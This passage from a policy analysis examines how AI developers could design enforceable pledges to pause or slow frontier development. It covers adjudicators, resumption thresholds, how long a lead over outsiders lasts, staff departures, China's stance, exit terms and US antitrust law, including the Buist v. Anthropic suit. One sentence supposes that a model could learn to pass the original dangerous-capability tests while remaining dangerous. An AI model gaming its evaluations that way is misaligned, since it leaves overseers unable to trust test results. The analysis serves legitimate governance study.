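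Neither method helps much if a company can ignore the outcome. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Signatories would therefore have to promise in advance to follow the adjudicator's ruling, even if they think it is wrong.

### Who may end a pause

Developers are poorly placed to decide when restraint should end. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a binding rule, the others would want to resume before the company whose model had failed. A vote doesn't solve this. Suppose A's model triggered a pause and will take six months to fix, while B, C, D and E could be ready in one month. Under majority rule, the four would vote to resume and leave A behind, so A would have a strong reason to hide the next failed test. If the vote had to be unanimous, A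 could keep its rivals waiting for the full six months.

An outside adjudicator could instead release each developer once its own models met the standard. This would be fairer to the four, but it would leave A with the same reason to hide a failure. Keeping everyone paused until A was ready would remove that reason, though it would also reward A for working slowly. As a compromise, the adjudicator could hold the others for a fixed period, such as two months, and then release those that pass.

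Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard for stopping. Suppose a model fails if it completes more than 10 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and the result can vary by two percentage points between tests. A model that scores 11 percent and later 9 percent may not have changed. If developers can resume only when the model scores below 5 percent, a pass is much more likely to reflect a real improvement. They also suggest a wider and more demanding set of tests for resuming, since a model that has learned to pass the original ones could still be dangerous.

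The contract also has to specify what happens if the adjudicator can't reach a decision. If restraint continues by default, a divided panel can halt five companies indefinitely, and few developers would sign on those terms. If restraint lapses at a deadline, a developer can end its own pause by withholding evidence or refusing to answer questions until then. The contract could therefore count time toward the deadline only while the developer is cooperating.

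## Developers that never sign, and how a pledge ends

A pledge binds only the developers that sign it. While they hold back, any developer outside it can win their customers, hire their staff and catch up with their technology. The faster outsiders do this, the less time signatories will be willing to continue, even if they all keep their word.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose outsiders, working at their usual pace, would need *L* months to reach the signatories' current level, and the signatories slow their research to a fraction *s* of the outsiders' pace. Each month, the outsiders make one month of progress and the signatories make *s* months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months. The lead therefore lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

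| Lead at the start | Full stop | Quarter of the outsiders' pace | Half pace | Three-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |

If signatories slow to half pace instead of stopping, their lead lasts twice as long, but the total delay is the same. With a six-month lead, signatories at half pace make six months of progress in the year before the outsiders draw level. At the outsiders' pace, that progress would have taken six months, so the delay is six months, the same as with a full stop. The delay always equals the original lead if signatories would otherwise have moved at the outsiders' pace.

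Amodei accepted a limit of this kind in his September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. But he also hoped to gain a year or two, which would require a lead of that length unless something slowed the outsiders as well.

### How far behind the outsiders are

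Most estimates put the lead at well under a year. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, he counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

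The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the overall gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month gap for China's open-weight models, citing Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

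On these numbers, a full halt could last two to seven months before an outsider caught up, and a slowdown to half pace could last four to 14 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, which is hard to use in a pledge because it doesn't show how long outsiders would need to close it.

All these estimates have weaknesses. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lead is longer. Outsiders may have unreleased models too. His method also measures how long ago the leaders were at a given level, but the formula depends on how long outsiders will take to reach the leaders' current level. If outsiders progress half as fast as the leaders did, they would take about six months to close a 93-day gap.

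### Copying, theft and chips

The formula also treats the two groups as independent, although outsiders learn a great deal from the leaders. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead is effectively an illusion if China can take much of it overnight by stealing model weights, copying secret algorithms or distilling models, which means training its own models on the outputs of stronger ones. In that case, a six-month lead doesn't allow six months of restraint. Parrack sees this as a reason for pacing, because companies could use the time to improve their security.

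A lead can also last longer if followers rely on copying, since they may slow down when there is less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts a lag of a year or two for about a decade while it catches up in chip production. Suppose half of the outsiders' progress comes from copying, and that half slows as much as the signatories do. If the signatories stop completely, the outsiders continue at half their usual pace, and a three-month lead lasts six months. If the signatories go at half pace, the outsiders go at three-quarter pace, and the lead lasts a year.

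Outsiders would probably not slow down immediately, because they could still copy what the signatories had already released. How much they could copy depends on what the pledge restrains. If signatories stop training but keep selling their best models, outsiders can go on distilling those models until there is little left to learn from them. If signatories withhold a finished model from the public, outsiders can't query it, though they could still steal it.

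The supply of chips affects the outsiders' pace too. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and quotes an analyst who blames American export controls. But some chips get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

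Amodei's September plan relied on such controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. By the formula, a three-month lead would support a one-year stop only if the controls cut the outsiders' pace to a quarter of what it is now.

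### Losing customers before losing the lead

Outsiders can take business from the signatories without catching up, because a customer only needs a model that is good enough for the job and may prefer a cheaper one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 percent and another by 20 percent, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise.

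If a signatory with annual revenue of $50 billion loses 2 percent of its remaining business to outsiders each month, its annual revenue will be about $2.9 billion lower after three months and about $10.8 billion lower after a year. A long slowdown may therefore cost more in sales than a short stop that delays progress by the same amount. The losses at half pace would probably be smaller than these figures, because the signatory's products would keep improving.

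### Staff who leave for a developer that hasn't paused

Employees who leave a signatory can take its technical lead to a developer that hasn't signed. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, argues that a pause would fall hardest on the researchers who make models more capable. These researchers tend to have high status and many years at the company, so they can rally colleagues against the decision. They also know things that would help a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees put pressure on the company by threatening to leave together for a rival.

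When a researcher leaves a signatory for a developer that hasn't signed, the signatory loses the researcher and the outsider speeds up. Suppose recruits from the signatories make outsiders 20 percent faster. If the signatories stop completely, a three-month lead then lasts 2.5 months instead of three. If they continue at half pace, it lasts about 4.3 months instead of six. The new employer may also be less careful, so the pause may move dangerous work to a place with weaker safeguards. A company that expects this has a strong reason never to pause.

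The post suggests that companies warn staff early, perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause, and keep a current plan for who would do what. They could offer staff safety projects or, for those who don't want them, paid leave for several years if necessary. A commenter added that companies should pay mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause. An employee with a large stake in future profits loses by staying at a company that has paused, and can recover some of the loss by joining one that hasn't.

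Moving people to safety work seems the most practical of these ideas, and Anthropic did so in November without pausing its research altogether. Another commenter doubted that paid leave would work for long. It keeps experienced researchers off the market, but newcomers can learn the same skills, and AI systems may eventually do the work. If a signatory paid 500 such researchers $2 million a year each to stay, it would spend $1 billion a year, which a large developer could afford for a while.

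### Whether the lead is worth spending

The most common objection to restraint among American companies is that China would not join in. After Amodei's essay, David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down lets adversaries who don't share these worries catch up. The economist Christian Catalini had already put the same objection to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

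*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead.

This is a good objection to an open-ended halt by American companies alone. It's weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which would use up only part of the lead. Amodei said that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without giving up any of the American lead. His company, Anthropic, argued in a policy paper on competition with China that democracies must stay ahead and avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

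Parrack gives the most detailed argument that American developers could pace themselves without losing their lead. He thinks America's main advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, and that its research lead of a few months matters less. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. The American developer could then run its research at about 53 percent of full speed and still match the Chinese developer's pace. In the formula, *s* would be 1 and the lead would never shrink.

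Parrack adds that haste causes its own delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. And even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them.

The estimate of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with recent history. If American developers were moving that much faster, their lead should have grown, but Asia Society's figures show it shrinking by at least nine months. Followers probably gain from copying and knowing in advance what works. Parrack's calculation may describe a race between equals better than one between a leader and its imitators. He also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls failed.

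Others question what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it should be, and how a slightly better model turns into military dominance. Asia Society sees no finish line in AI development and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If they are right, signatories could let an outsider catch up without disaster, and could keep their pledge after losing the lead.

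Some people who want much more restraint accept that the American lead is short, and conclude that companies need a deal with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

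A deal with China would still leave other developers outside it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide. Their draft treaty would therefore track AI chips everywhere and prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations.

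### What China has said

China's response to the 2026 proposals was mostly hostile. Stan reports that its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei proposed to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the state-run Global Times, concluded that the companies were trying to protect their dominance of the market.

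Objections continued after the second essay. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese state on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy rather than to hold the technology back. Chinese experts did support safety measures and global cooperation, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). The experts Qi quotes also wanted major economies to coordinate more.

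These replies show little about how China would respond to a matching offer, because it hasn't received one. Amodei's September plan included an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he also wanted American companies to slow down by no more than their lead, and asked Washington to restrict China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese developer that accepted those terms would have agreed to stay behind. Gao's remark is more discouraging for a joint pledge because he rejected limits on development in general, but he is an adviser and was not announcing government policy. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have offered to slow down if American ones do.

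### A fixed term

Signatories can't count on outsiders to wait, so the terms for ending a pledge may matter as much to them as the terms for starting it. The simplest option is a fixed end date. This makes signing easier, because a board can work out what a six-month delay would cost and knows it has promised nothing more.

But a known end date weakens the threat that deters signatories from breaking the pledge. Suppose the payoffs in the five-developer example are monthly, and the others need three months to notice a breach and respond. A developer that breaks the pledge then gets 16 a month for three months, or 48 in total, and 0 after that. With five months left, keeping the pledge is worth 50, so the developer keeps it. With four months left, keeping it is worth only 40, so the developer does better by breaking it. Each signatory can foresee that the others will be tempted near the end,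 so it has a reason to break the pledge even earlier.

An uncertain end date avoids this problem. If each month carries a 10 percent chance that the pledge will end, the parties never know which months will be the last. The expected payoff from keeping the pledge is always 100, compared with about 43 from breaking it. A contract could have a similar effect by ending restraint when an adjudicator finds that safeguards are good enough. If the parties prefer a fixed date, they have to rely on bonds to deter late breaches.

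A fixed end date also encourages signatories to prepare in ways the contract permits. They can collect data, order chips and plan experiments, then all start on the same day. The contract could reduce this rush by lifting the limits in stages, for example by allowing half the usual computing power for research in the first two months.

### Notice of withdrawal

A right to withdraw reassures a developer that fears being trapped. But if a signatory can leave without notice, the others have to be ready for that at any moment, and their safest preparation is to plan a breakout of their own. A notice period of, say, three months gives them time to respond openly.

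The contract has to specify whether the others remain bound during the three-month notice period. If they do, everyone can resume training on the same day, and the departing developer's only advantage is that it knew its plans before the others did. If the others can resume as soon as it gives notice, the departing developer falls three months behind. That discourages casual exits, but a developer that has decided to leave would then do better to resume training in secret than to give notice.

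Secret work before the notice is a danger under either rule. If a developer trains in secret for six months, gives three months' notice and keeps training throughout, it can leave with nine months of work that its rivals haven't done. Notice should therefore trigger an immediate inspection, with the developer's bond at stake. The notice period must also be short compared with the signatories' lead over outsiders. If outsiders are three months behind and the signatories have stopped completely, six months' notice would hold a developer in place for three months after an outsider had passed it.

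### Dissolution when an outsider catches up

A pledge could instead include a clause that dissolves it when an outsider gets too close. This clause would resemble the escape clauses in individual companies' policies, but an adjudicator would apply it, and it would release all the signatories together. It would remove the main fear about outsiders, so it would probably do more than any other term to persuade a worried developer to sign.

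Signatories need time to restart, so if a large training run takes two months to prepare, the pledge should dissolve when outsiders are two months behind. If signatories begin with a six-month lead and stop training completely, the pledge would then last four months instead of six. A signatory that has secretly prepared can restart faster than the others, so the contract could let all signatories make the same preparations openly.

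Whether a pledge ends could depend on how the gap to the frontier is measured. A pledge set to end once an open-weight model came within three months of the frontier would have ended on 4 November by Raschka's measure, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed. In cybersecurity, outsiders weren't close to the three-month limit.

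Raschka's measure would also fail during a pause. If signatories released nothing new for six months and an outsider then matched their best model, his method would put the outsider six months behind, even though nobody was ahead of it. An adjudicator should therefore compare capabilities directly. On 3 December, the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A contract might dissolve when the difference fell below 10 points, though the parties would have to agree in advance on which version of the index to use.

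A clause like this could also let a signatory that regrets the pledge escape it by helping an outsider catch up. The signatory might license technology to the outsider or do little to stop it from distilling the signatory's models. The adjudicator should therefore ask how the outsider closed the gap, and should not release a signatory that helped.

### Less restraint instead of none

Signatories could also agree to switch to a lower level of restraint when the first becomes too hard to sustain. With a six-month lead, they might stop completely for three months and then continue at half pace. The remaining three-month lead would last another six months, so the pledge would last nine months. If they could instead match the outsiders' pace after the stop, they would keep the three-month lead indefinitely but gain only half as much delay.

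A lower level of restraint also makes secret work less rewarding. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that cheats for six months gains three months on rivals working at half speed, compared with six if they had stopped. The bond can therefore be smaller. Fewer researchers are also likely to leave, because the company still has interesting work for them.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer may push for the lower level as soon as the higher one becomes burdensome. The contract can limit this by letting only the adjudicator make the change, and by setting a minimum that applies whatever outsiders do. Good candidates for that minimum would be third-party evaluators, monitoring of AI agents during training, and strong protection of model weights. These measures slow development far less than a halt does, and signatories would need them most once an outsider had caught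 up and the race had resumed.

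## Whether antitrust law allows such pledges

Pledges of restraint involve competitors coordinating how fast they build or sell their products, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent. American courts treat an agreement among rivals to limit supply as one of the most serious violations because it usually leaves customers with less choice and higher prices. No court is publicly known to have ruled on an agreement among AI developers to hold back for safety, so lawyers must reason from cases about engineers, carmakers and cinemas.

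### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Because it covers only joint action, a developer that decides by itself to delay a model does not break section 1, even if its rivals later do the same for their own reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, therefore finds little antitrust risk in a truly voluntary pause.

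An agreement doesn't have to be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to set minimum ticket prices at cinemas that showed its films later. The letter named all eight, so each knew that the others had received it. The Supreme Court held that knowing the plan called for joint action and going along with it was enough, without proof that the distributors had talked to one another.

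Companies can also behave alike without agreeing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot go ahead on parallel conduct alone, and that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. If OpenAI and Google each delayed a model after the same hacking scare, a plaintiff would need to allege more than the delays themselves.

### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

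Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, the court chooses between two tests. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. The usual examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can reply that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

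Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. An agreement to improve products more slowly is less clearly an output restriction, since customers can still buy as much as they want. But in 1969, the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies settled before trial, so no court decided which legal test applied, but the government was willing to treat slower innovation as a harm.

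Developers could argue that the rule of reason should apply because a pause for safety is new. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a restriction on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to apply that rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and they have none with pauses triggered by a model's test results.

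However, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to justify the per se rule again for each industry. The comparison with sport is also weak, because companies can sell AI models without agreeing on a pause.

### Why courts distrust safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, developers may not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it makes the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended the ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the association could not ask a court to treat its profession as an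 exception.

The Supreme Court took the same position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it rejected the association's request for special treatment based on the social value of college sports and told it to take that argument to Congress. Most proposals for pacing rest on a similar claim, that competition makes AI development too dangerous.

Felstead thinks a court might still view monitored pauses triggered by tests more favorably, because AI's risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and fall mainly on people who aren't party to any transaction. There is some precedent for weighing wider social benefits. In 1993, an appeals court told a trial judge to consider the educational benefits of an agreement among elite universities not to compete for students by offering more financial aid.

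Developers would probably do better to argue that their agreement improves the product. For example, hospitals might buy more AI if every supplier had to pass the same security test. That is a benefit to competition, so a court can weigh it. The argument hardly works for a six-month halt, during which customers get nothing new.

### One company's offer

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so. This was an offer by one company, and Section 1 doesn't apply to an offer that nobody accepts.

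The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has separate power over unfair methods of competition. It uses that power against companies that invite rivals to collude, even if the rivals don't respond. In 2006, it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. On a public call with investors, the chief executive had described how Valassis would price its inserts if its only competitor cooperated. A public offer about AI safety is much less suspicious than one about prices, but making the offer in public would not by itself protect a developer.

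OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to success is also an offer by one company. Felstead thinks stopping could count as a purely unilateral act. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting the project, and the two companies would presumably have to agree on how. He concludes that carrying out the promise could violate section 1.

### Several offers that fit together

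Suppose five developers each publish the statement "We will hold back our next model if the other four do." Each can say it was only describing its own policy, as a shop does when it promises to match a competitor's prices. But together the five statements contain all the terms of a bargain. If all five developers then hold back, a plaintiff could compare them to the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, who joined a plan knowing that it called for joint action.

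The developers' best protection would be for each to have a good reason to hold back independently. For example, a developer might hold back because its model failed a test, whatever its rivals did. In the five-developer example with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no developer has such a reason, because each one's payoff is 6 higher if it releases. If the developers hold back anyway, a court could reasonably infer that they had agreed to.

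In an assurance game, each developer does better by holding back if it expects the others to. Holding back is therefore weaker evidence of an agreement than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by going ahead whatever the others do. This gives developers that see themselves in an assurance game a better legal defence than those that admit to being in a prisoner's dilemma.

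### A signed pledge and a shared auditor

A signed threshold pledge leaves no doubt about the agreement, and it may create legal risk even before it takes effect. Felstead cites the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which treats the agreement itself as the offence in criminal cases, whether or not anyone has acted on it. If a pledge needs five signatures and three developers have signed, they could argue that they won't have agreed to anything until the fifth developer signs. A prosecutor could reply that they have already agreed on the plan and are only waiting for others to join.

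In Alaga and Schuett's mutual-auditor scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and a failed test at one company can stop work at all of them. Felstead thinks this is more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But he thinks it could still work like a coordinated restriction, because one company's failed test limits another's output.

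In 2015, an appeals court found that Apple had organised an agreement among five book publishers to raise the price of e-books, even though it had signed a separate, similar contract with each one. The same reasoning could apply to an assurance contract, because each developer signs on condition that the others sign.

| Form | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
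| A developer holds back alone | No | Low |
| One developer makes a public conditional offer | Not unless a rival accepts | Low under section 1, but the FTC may object |
| Several developers make matching offers | Disputed | Moderate, and higher if they all then hold back |
| Developers sign separate contracts with one auditor | Probably | Substantial, with some chance of the rule of reason |
| Developers sign a threshold pledge | Yes | High, with a serious risk of automatic illegality |
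| A law requires all of them to hold back | No | Little or none |

### Why a credible pledge is riskier

Developers who pledge restraint face the same problems as members of an unlawful cartel, who have to agree on terms, detect cheating and punish it. A pledge that solves these problems will therefore look a lot like a cartel. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire", because commitments, notification, verification and penalties would also help prove that the agreement exists and what its terms are.

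| Feature of the pledge | How it helps developers trust one another | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A written activation threshold | Nobody has to hold back alone | Each signed because the others did |
| Evaluators who report to all signatories | Cheating is easier to notice | Competitors monitored one another's output |
| A bond | Cheating costs more than it gains | Competitors punished anyone who competed |
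| Confidential signatures | A failed pledge harms nobody's reputation | Competitors hid their dealings |
| Draft conditions exchanged in advance | Developers find terms they can all accept | The drafts record a negotiation |

The design of the pledge can reduce some of these risks. If the developers publish its text, it is harder to call it a secret cartel, even if the law firm keeps the signatures confidential until enough developers have signed. Evaluators can tell the adjudicator whether a developer has complied without passing its release dates or technical plans to rivals. But the agreement still carries some antitrust risk, and the developers can't remove it without losing the assurance they wanted.

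The developers' replies to Amodei in September were too vague for rivals to rely on, but that vagueness now helps their lawyers on the antitrust question.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

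The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

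The plaintiffs also emphasize two remarks about antitrust law. Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, safety talks between companies, and that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some of them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

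The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent. They add that no waiver exists and that no agency compelled the companies to act.

The request for a waiver seems weak evidence of wrongdoing. A careful company asks whether a plan is legal before carrying it out, and courts would discourage such questions if they treated them as admissions of guilt. Altman's remark is more awkward for the defendants, but he was talking about work to give people confidence in safety, which might mean shared tests rather than slower development. Lehane's statement may matter most, because it confirms that competitors had been working together in private, and the plaintiffs would want to know what they discussed.

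Huamani also reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' July statement. The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

None of this has been proved. The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment, and no detailed public answer from them or ruling in the case is publicly known. Their most obvious defence is that the executives endorsed an idea but never agreed on a pace of development. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had changed the terms on which they supplied films, whereas three executives who publicly agree with a rival's essay on the day it appears have not necessarily changed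 how their companies operate.

Anthropic's November measures could complicate this defence. The plaintiffs might argue that Anthropic was keeping its side of the bargain when it delayed training and paused releases. Anthropic could reply that it acted alone, and that no rival is known to have matched either step.

### What the plaintiffs want

According to Stan, the plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial. To win damages, they would have to prove how much better the products would have been without the agreement, which is very hard to measure.

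Damages could still be large. Suppose the four companies together have 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $12 billion a year. If a jury found that a slowdown had made a year's subscriptions worth 5 percent less, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion once tripled. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from one defendant, and that defendant could not make the others contribute.

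In the five-developer example, if a payoff of 6 is again worth $2.5 billion, a $1.8 billion bill is a loss of about 4.3. A developer that gains 10 from a pledge signed by all five would still benefit after paying the bill, but one that gains only 2 from a three-signature pledge would not. A court order would be a bigger threat to the full pledge because it would also end the restraint.

### Requests for an exemption

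Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company from competition, so the administration was accusing them of trying to shut out rivals.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want more safety regulation but also want antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Huamani quotes Republican Senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

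*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a smaller change earlier in the year, a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. No such exemption is publicly known to have become law.

Asking for both a law that sets the pace and an antitrust exemption can be consistent, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. The law may take years, and an exemption would let companies act in the meantime. But under a law, Congress or a regulator decides how much restraint the public needs, while a broad exemption leaves that decision to the companies, which profit from weaker competition.

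In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and instead propose a way to structure AI safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests, because several existing procedures offer some protection and oversight.

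Critics are right to oppose a broad exemption. Competition from Chinese models has recently pushed American developers to cut prices, and companies that could freely discuss the pace of development might also find ways to protect their margins. A narrow exemption would be easier to defend. It could apply only to a published agreement with an end date, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and require an outside body to confirm that the danger still exists. Felstead, who wants clearer protection for safety work, also opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

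### Asking the agencies first

Developers could show the Justice Department a draft pledge and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the pledge. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the department could encourage AI companies to apply. A favourable letter would make a federal prosecution unlikely. But it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not prevent a case like *Buist*.

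General guidance could help more companies at once. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work. New guidelines could specify when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Courts often find such guidelines persuasive but don't have to follow them.

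### Setting standards together

Competitors regularly agree on safety standards for products such as electrical equipment, and courts normally judge these agreements under the rule of reason. AI developers could use a standards body to agree on how to test models for hacking ability or how to protect model weights. Each company would then decide for itself when to release a model. A standard that banned all training for six months would be much harder to defend, because it would limit output directly.

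The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives extra protection to joint research and to standards bodies. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the parties have notified the government. For standards work, the limit on damages protects the standards body but not the competitors that take part. Felstead notes that the act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover a joint project to develop safety tests but not a pledge to stop when a model fails one.

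### Agreements led by the government

The Defense Production Act of 1950 contains a procedure that comes closer to what developers need. The president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defence, a term the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies that keep to the approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

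Congress designed the procedure mainly to increase supply, so a court might question its use to slow AI development. An agreement to keep AI agents out of power grids and hospitals would fit better than a general limit on progress. Any such agreement would also need the president's support, and Trump has rejected calls for AI regulation.

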